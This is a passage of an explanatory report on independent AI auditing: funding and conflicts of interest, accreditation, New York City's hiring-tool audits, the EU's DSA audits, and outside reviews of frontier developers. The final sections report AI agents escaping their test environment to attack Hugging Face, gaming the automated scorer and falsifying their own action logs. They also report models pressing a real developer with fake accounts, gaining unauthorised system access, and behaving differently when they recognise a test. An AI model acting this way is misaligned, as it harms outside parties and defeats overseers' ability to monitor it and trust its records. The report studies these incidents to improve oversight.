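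Making investors pay would remove this temptation, but few would have a reason to subscribe if they could use public ratings for free. New York's attorney general tried a smaller fix in 2008, reaching an agreement with the agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. An agency could then keep its fee even if the company disliked the rating. An AI auditor could ask for the same terms, but the developer would still decide whether to hire it again.

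### Few auditors, with close ties to developers

The auditee-pays problem is more acute in AI auditing because the auditors are small and the developers are large. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small assessors can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. A large accounting firm can survive losing a client, but a 30-person research group might have to lay off half its staff.

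New US schemes may write auditors' conflicts of interest into law. Several would recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their own IVOs.

An assessor that takes no money from developers may still need their permission to see anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant this access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer that disliked a report could invite a different assessor next time.

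Assessors that rely on public models and their own research are more independent of developers. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety group Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". However, such assessors have less access to evidence such as internal models and decision records.

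Staff move between AI developers and auditors because few other people know how frontier models work. Miles Brundage led policy work at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes audits of such companies. Former employees are useful to auditors because they know which records exist and who really makes decisions. But an auditor who hopes to be hired by the developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left it may be judging a friend's work or their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The field would lose much less expertise from a ban on auditing a former employer than from a ban on all auditing.

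Donors can also link auditors to developers. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two major donors to AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. When an auditor receives a grant from someone who has invested in the developer, readers of the audit report should know about it, because the investor could lose money if the report is unfavorable. The grant alone does not prove that the investor influenced the auditor.

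### Who else could pay?

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor, which puts the cost on the business that creates the risk. Standard contracts, published fees and a ban on payments that depend on the audit's result would better protect the auditor's independence, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor when the contract ends.

A levy would make the industry pay for audits without any developer paying its own auditor directly. The PCAOB already depends on a levy, the accounting support fee. Suppose ten frontier developers have combined revenue of $100 billion, and auditing each one costs $5 million a year. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise the $50 million needed. A developer with revenue of $200 million would pay $100,000 towards its own $5 million audit, so a small company could afford the same scrutiny as a large one. The largest developers would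 probably object to subsidising their competitors.

Someone also has to run the pool and assign the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. Combining these jobs would be efficient, but an auditor that fell out with that body could lose its accreditation and its income at once.

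Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. The Institute for Law and AI therefore proposes mandatory insurance as an alternative to letting developers hire their own certifiers. But the incentive stops at the losses the policy covers. An insurer that owes at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one. An insurer competing for customers may also accept a cheap audit.

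Governments can pay for work that no company would buy, such as an audit method that others can reuse. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support a market of assessors through grants and competitions, alongside a clear accreditation scheme. The drawback of government funding is political control. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed, or that buys their products for its military, has reasons to avoid unfavorable audit findings.

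Philanthropists can act faster than a legislature, and their money suits research and early trials. It is a poor basis for a permanent inspection system because donors can lose interest and their funding doesn't oblige developers to admit auditors.

For frontier developers, a levy combined with having an outside body assign the auditors comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Until a law or an industry agreement sets up such a system, developers will probably keep paying their auditors directly, and readers of an audit should at least be able to find out how much of the auditor's income comes from the developer.

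### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, to assess certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know and how much time it should spend on an audit.

Suppose the developer of the triage tool hires a certifier that normally inspects information security systems. The accreditation body would ask whether anyone on the audit team understood machine learning and the risks of using it in hospitals. It would review the certifier's files and might send its own assessor to watch an audit. It would also check that the certifier had not helped the developer design the system it was certifying, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids. If the certifier failed these checks, it could lose its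 accreditation, and hospitals would have reason to doubt its certificates.

The developer would still choose and pay the certifier, which in turn pays the accreditation body. EU law limits certifiers' choice of accreditation body by allowing each country only one. Even official recognition does not guarantee that a certifier is reliable, as failures among the EU's notified bodies have shown.

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 also does not show that a firm can break through a model's safeguards or detect a secret training run. For that kind of work, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities.

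An accreditation programme should test what auditors can find as well as what they have studied. An accreditor could give each candidate a copy of a system with ten planted faults, some in the software and some in the records, and count how many the candidate reports. It could also include copies with no planted faults, to identify auditors who report faults everywhere. Good results would help new firms compete with well-known ones, which matters when there are so few auditors.

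### Conditions for a sound assessment

In September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier companies. Under these conditions, the companies should not own or govern the evaluator's organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its methods, its access and the broader terms of the work.

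The letter also asks each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. This helps when findings can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as with safety culture. If three teams examine the same records and one reaches a much more negative conclusion, readers learn that the evidence is open to interpretation, which a single agreed report might hide.

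The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on whether an assessment examines the right things. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. One of its examples is New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

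These warnings imply that a sound scheme must start from the ways a system could do serious harm, include the people most exposed to that harm, and benefit the public more than it benefits the developer. An independent auditor can still fail to meet these requirements. For example, an audit of the triage tool could satisfy every condition in the evaluators' letter and report the tool's average accuracy truthfully, but never examine how the tool scores patients who cannot describe their symptoms in the local language.

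## What happened where audits of algorithms became compulsory?

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but researchers have struggled to find the audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of each of the largest online platforms, and the platforms published their first reports in 2024. These audits are easy to find, and nearly all of them ended in a negative opinion.

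### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants for a job or promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor calculates 23 impact ratios against the most selected group: one for each sex, one for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and one for each combination of sex and category. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

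Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation.

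Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of the Asian women scored above the median, against 75% of the Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women was 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws still forbid discrimination, so the published results could help someone sue the employer.

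An auditor must not have helped develop the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But auditors don't need a licence, the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the company being audited can choose and pay its own.

### Searching for the audits

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for shops, warehouses or restaurants.

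*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search for every audit published up to early November 2024. It took hundreds of hours and found more audits, 116 in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy could no longer compare the two.

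### Exempt or breaking the law?

Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, so a missing audit does not show that the employer broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

If an employer draws up its shortlist by giving a tool's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's opinion 35% and years of experience 25%, the tool needs an audit because its score has the largest weight. If the employer changes the first two weights to 37% and 38%, the tool no longer needs one, even though the software is the same and the shortlist may hardly change. Applicants cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell whether the tool needs an audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 people working with the law, attributes the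 narrow definition to industry lobbying and reports that most companies considered their tools exempt.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. When no audit can be found, the employer may have no such tool or may consider its tool exempt. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has decided not to publish or has posted where nobody can find it. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, but outsiders cannot tell from the website which one applies.

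The compliance rate can't be calculated from the 14 audits at 267 employers without knowing how many of those employers the law covered. The rate would be 70% if it covered 20 of them, but only 7% if it covered 200. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One reported that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour.

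Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues estimate that a full year of violations would cost an employer at most $547,500. Publishing a low ratio, however, could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive case. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The city could require every large employer to file a yearly statement saying whether it uses a covered tool, which would make employers' silence easier to interpret. A false statement would itself be a violation, and the filings would give inspectors a list of employers to check.

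### What the published audits measured

In the audits that did appear, Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one. The number of ratios in a full audit, 23, helps explain the difference. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one that low.

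Neither figure is a good estimate of how hiring tools treat people, because employers may have withheld the worst audits. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below the four-fifths threshold for at least one group.

Missing data make the published ratios uncertain too. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women, and another 200 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio for women is 48% ÷ 50%, or 0.96. If those 200 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 240 ÷ 700, or 34%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If the tool selected all 200, the ratio would be 1.26.

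Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%. The city does not let auditors use software to guess an applicant's race or sex, which avoids errors from wrong guesses but leaves the data missing.

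Some audits had little connection with the tool in use. Test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants, was used in 16% of the reports. Some of these audits used scores from a random number generator, which would make almost any tool look fair because random scores are the same on average for all groups. Other audits pooled applicants from several employers, as the rules also allow, and readers often could not tell how many came from the employer that posted the report.

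Comparing scores against the median can also miss differences among the top applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The rates are equal, so the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. An auditor could report this difference, but the city's rules do not require it.

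Despite these problems, companies made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said the department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

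The low number of complaints may reflect flaws in the complaints system more than employers' compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer suspected of the violation. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits.

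The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. Because the Comptroller's review covered only those 32, it could not show how many other companies should have published an audit but had not.

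The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

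Sources disagree about what the department could do without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. The law lets the city's lawyers bring any proceeding needed to correct a violation, which supports the Comptroller's view that the city can act, but it does not specifically give inspectors a right to examine an employer's software.

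The city's attitude has since changed. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the US Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

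More staff will help the department only if it also looks at employers that haven't published audits. The department could start with vendors' customer lists and ask each New York employer on them how it uses the tool's output.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's regime covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37 of the DSA, each must pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. The audit covers much more than one algorithm. The duties it checks range from fairly specific ones, such as letting users label their posts as advertising, to very broad ones, such as assessing "systemic risks". According to Dahlgren and Wagner (2025), these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections and victims of gender-based violence.

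*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) states that the auditor must give reasonable assurance, not just limited assurance. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists three possible audit opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The platform then has a month to adopt a plan that carries out the recommendations or justifies not doing so.

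Large accounting and consulting firms do much of this auditing. EY audited several of the platforms, and X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for the first round and BDO for the second.

### Nearly everyone fails

In the first round, 18 of 19 services received a negative opinion, with Wikipedia the exception, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Platforms published the second round in late November and early December 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 negative opinions, a positive one for the adult site Stripchat, and a positive one with comments for Snapchat. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports. The third round is due in late 2026.

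The results look much better in a count by the audit firm KPMG (2026). The share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the share that were positive with comments fell from 17% to 15% and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG appears to have counted the auditors' conclusions on individual duties, since almost no platform had a positive opinion overall.

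The two sets of figures are consistent if a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor examines 40 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%, which is close to the 19 negative opinions out of 21. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide for investors and advertisers, because it is the same whether a platform failed one duty or 20. They would learn more from the conclusions on the duties they care about.

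The improvement from 11% to 6% is encouraging, but it does not prove that platforms became safer. Platforms may have fixed real problems or learned what auditors wanted to see. The second round also included new platforms, and at least one platform from the first round had a new auditor.

### Where auditors would not conclude

Auditors sometimes give no opinion on a duty. KPMG (2025) found such disclaimers in the first round, and its later comparison reports that European Commission investigations still limited the overall conclusions in the second. Auditors have some reason to be cautious about a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission has stronger powers and may reach a different conclusion. But this leaves readers without an independent opinion on some of the duties that worry the regulator most.

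DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes the opinions in FTI's audit of X as relatively critical compared with those of other auditors, including on duties that the Commission was investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Companies change auditors for many reasons, but DSA Observatory sees the switch as an alternative to carrying out FTI's recommendations. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result and bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, but neither rule protects an auditor that a platform drops after one year.

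### How good are the platform audits?

Researchers still know little about how well these audits work, as Solarova and Pecher (2026) note in a study of audit reports on three duties: the limits on profiling children, the transparency of recommender systems, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data. These duties concern algorithms directly, so an auditor who only reads policies could miss a violation. For example, a platform might have a sincere policy against profiling children while its advertising model infers their age from the videos they watch.

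Another weakness is that the law often states a duty without defining how well a platform must perform it. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the audit benchmarks themselves. Under the disclosure duty described in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, users such as influencers must be able to declare paid posts, and other users must be able to see the declaration. One platform could require itself only to have a disclosure button, while another could require that most viewers notice the label, and both could get a positive conclusion for very different results.

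Broad risks are harder still to audit. An auditor can check whether a platform assessed the risk to elections and whether its reasoning fits the evidence, but it is much less clear what evidence would give reasonable assurance that the platform had reduced the risk enough. Dahlgren and Wagner weigh several quantitative and qualitative methods for such questions, and each has drawbacks.

The European Commission gives auditors a special role in its rules for these audits, because they can assess compliance early. It is unclear how much the Commission has used their findings. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before X's first audit report existed, so the audit cannot have prompted that investigation. The DSA Observatory questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits when enforcing the duties on systemic risk. An auditor's criticism has less effect if a platform can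 ignore it without attracting the regulator's attention.

### The two regimes compared

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Employers judge whether their own tools are covered | The Commission designates each platform by name |
| Criteria | A fixed calculation with no pass mark | Legal duties, many of them broad; platforms set some benchmarks |
| Access | Depends largely on what employers and vendors agree to share | Platforms must give auditors access to relevant data and premises |
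| Publication | A summary on each employer's website; no central collection | A report on each platform, which may be redacted, and its response to the recommendations |
| Enforcement | Up to $1,500 a day for each violation; mostly after complaints | The Commission can investigate without a complaint and fine a platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Designating platforms by name largely solves the problem of null compliance. Anyone with the list of designated platforms could see that Temu and XNXX had not published reports. A city cannot as easily name every employer that uses a hiring tool, but it could require employers to register their tools.

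Auditors' access to information differs just as much. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the training data or the inner workings. The city's law places no duty on the vendor, and Groves and colleagues found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. A DSA auditor deals directly with the company that built the system and has a right to request its records, but still needs the skill to know what to request.

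### Bad audits or bad laws?

These failures can be sorted by whether a skilled and honest auditor could have avoided them under the same law. Such an auditor would not have used random numbers in place of a tool's scores, or made several of the errors that Gerchick and colleagues found in New York, such as reporting selection rates that did not match the number of people selected. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because every group is compared with the most selected one.

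The law made some of these errors easier. The city deliberately set no requirements for test data, so that good practice could develop. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That freedom suits careful auditors, but employers can also exploit it by choosing a lenient one.

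New York's largest problems came from the way the city wrote the law, and better auditors could not have fixed them. Auditors could not audit an employer that claimed an exemption, make a client publish a bad result, or stop anyone from using a tool with a ratio of 0.33. The misrouted calls and the superficial review of 32 companies were failures of enforcement, which the department could have corrected without changing the law.

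The EU's law succeeded in getting platforms audited, and most of the remaining problems arise during and after the audits. Auditors could challenge a platform's easy benchmarks more often. When a duty is under investigation, they could explain what evidence they would need to give an opinion on it. The Commission could publish minimum benchmarks for the more specific duties and ask any platform that changes auditors after a critical report to explain why.

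## What have outside reviews of frontier AI developers found?

Few outsiders have examined a frontier developer using non-public information. METR, the non-profit that now has six staff inside Anthropic, carried out most of the published reviews. Government institutes in the UK and the US have also tested models. Most of this work falls short of a full audit because the reviewers had no agreed criteria. Most of it is closest to AAL-1 on the scale of AI Assurance Levels.

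METR's standard policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It still needs an invitation from developers to assess them.

### Two reviews from 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. A company cannot recall such a model, so OpenAI first trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It asked outside experts, including METR, to review the method. According to OpenAI's model card, the experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. OpenAI ran more experiments and clarified its paper. It concluded that even the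 modified model stayed below its threshold for high danger. The experts did not repeat OpenAI's experiments, but they gave their advice early enough for OpenAI to add to its evidence before release.

METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, five months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that this model and its successor, Opus 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help cause a later catastrophe. Examples include hiding flaws in code and corrupting the training data of future models.

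METR read unredacted drafts, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also interviewed key employees, had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Developers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR thought Opus 4 could act on bad goals "instinctually", without writing anything incriminating. It still considered this unlikely, partly because the model was not very capable.

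METR's review improved the argument Anthropic published. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic also disclosed more about how its models differed from earlier ones after METR recommended it. But METR had to accept many of Anthropic's answers in good faith, and its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

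### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

A year later, METR reviewed a much more ambitious argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model's goals or behaviour depart from what its developer intended and the result could be catastrophic. Anthropic judged that the risk from its models was low as of July 2026.

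Anthropic's case has three main parts. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at causing serious harm covertly. The second is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The third is that if a model did misbehave, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic is less confident about this third part if the model has pervasive hidden misalignment, and considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" in that case.

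METR gave its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

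The two organisations agree that the risk is low, but their reasons lead to different expectations about future models. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable model trained in the same way might be safe too, whereas if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the argument gets weaker with every improvement. By the time METR published the review, Anthropic had issued the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

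It is hard to be confident that a model has no hidden misalignment, because the number of lines of evidence matters much less than whether one fault could defeat them all. Anthropic relies on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models in adverse ways, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Suppose each of these would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If the four were independent, all of them would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If they all failed for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it suspected a test, the figure would still be 30%.

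METR's access made the most difference to its view of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and after reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review now know that METR found the withheld examples unfavorable, but they can't judge for themselves how serious those examples are.

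Weak monitoring matters because much of the monitoring happens after a model has acted. Anthropic's report distinguishes between reviewing records of a model's actions and blocking an action before it happens. Reviewing records may be enough if the company can undo the damage, for example by removing a hidden flaw from its code, but it helps little if a model has already copied itself to a computer outside the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses problems that Anthropic disclosed in its report, including agents that had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

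Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They began the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, and did not have that access. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

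Anthropic could have vetoed such a critical review but did not, which is some evidence of good faith. It is not clear that Anthropic changed its monitoring because of the review.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the report's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim, even after seeing the changes Anthropic planned to make.

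### Tests before release

Reviewing an argument takes months, so a developer that wants an outside opinion before launching a model usually gets a short test instead. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release on 9 June. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to set an upper bound on the model's abilities, so METR also relied on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

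For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied even more on the developer. Its September assessment drew primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. The work was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. If hard new tests take longer to write than new models take to train, outside testers will have to accept more and more of what developers tell them without checking it.

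Governments can bring expertise that private reviewers lack, particularly in security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), in one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

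AISI published this result on 4 August, eight weeks after the model's release, though it may have told Anthropic privately before then. A customer who bought access in June could not have taken the result into account. Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this is not the rate at which the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because AISI tested one kind of task with the safeguards removed.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a more conventional fault in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the product, and CAISI then attacked the released version. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with another technique into an attack that could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of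 learning about them, but customers had been exposed until then. A developer can act much more easily on a specific fault with a known remedy than on a finding that its safety argument is weak.

### When a model recognises a test

Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests cannot expose a model that hides its objectives whenever it recognises a test. A model can also look safer in tests without hiding anything, if it learned in training to respond cautiously to certain kinds of question.

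Even partial recognition can be enough to ruin a test. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use, and never in those it recognises. An evaluator runs 100 independent tests:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance it passes all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the first case, 100 clean results would provide strong evidence against this kind of misalignment, but in the last they would provide almost none, and the evaluator might not know which case applied.

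In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the full review, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests. Anthropic revised the report, and METR then reviewed the new version.

The same problem makes AISI's results harder to explain. When AISI and Anthropic investigated further, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Better training should also improve the models' behaviour with real customers, but recognising the test may not.

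Recognising a test can make a model look less safe, as well as safer. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to a real company, because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, study records of real use, or look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. Records of real use are the most convincing evidence, but waiting for the most dangerous behaviour to appear there is unacceptable.

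### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board as early as late May.

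OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. This was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

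Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through a shared software store. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, which the agents had already worked out how to produce. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters to auditors who rely on a company's logs. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained small falsifications.

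The investigation shows that outsiders can correct the public account of an incident within weeks. It did not cover much of what a customer would ask next, including the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether the company's remedies would work. As remedies, OpenAI said publicly that it had improved its monitoring and was strengthening the isolation of models under test.

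Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their unusually frank account shows that a reviewer can depend on a company even when the company doesn't pay it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, found by the company itself, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One outside partner built all four tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

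The company disclosed three cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, before METR had read any of them. The first search had missed this case because it left out a set of tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Had anyone checked the test environments?

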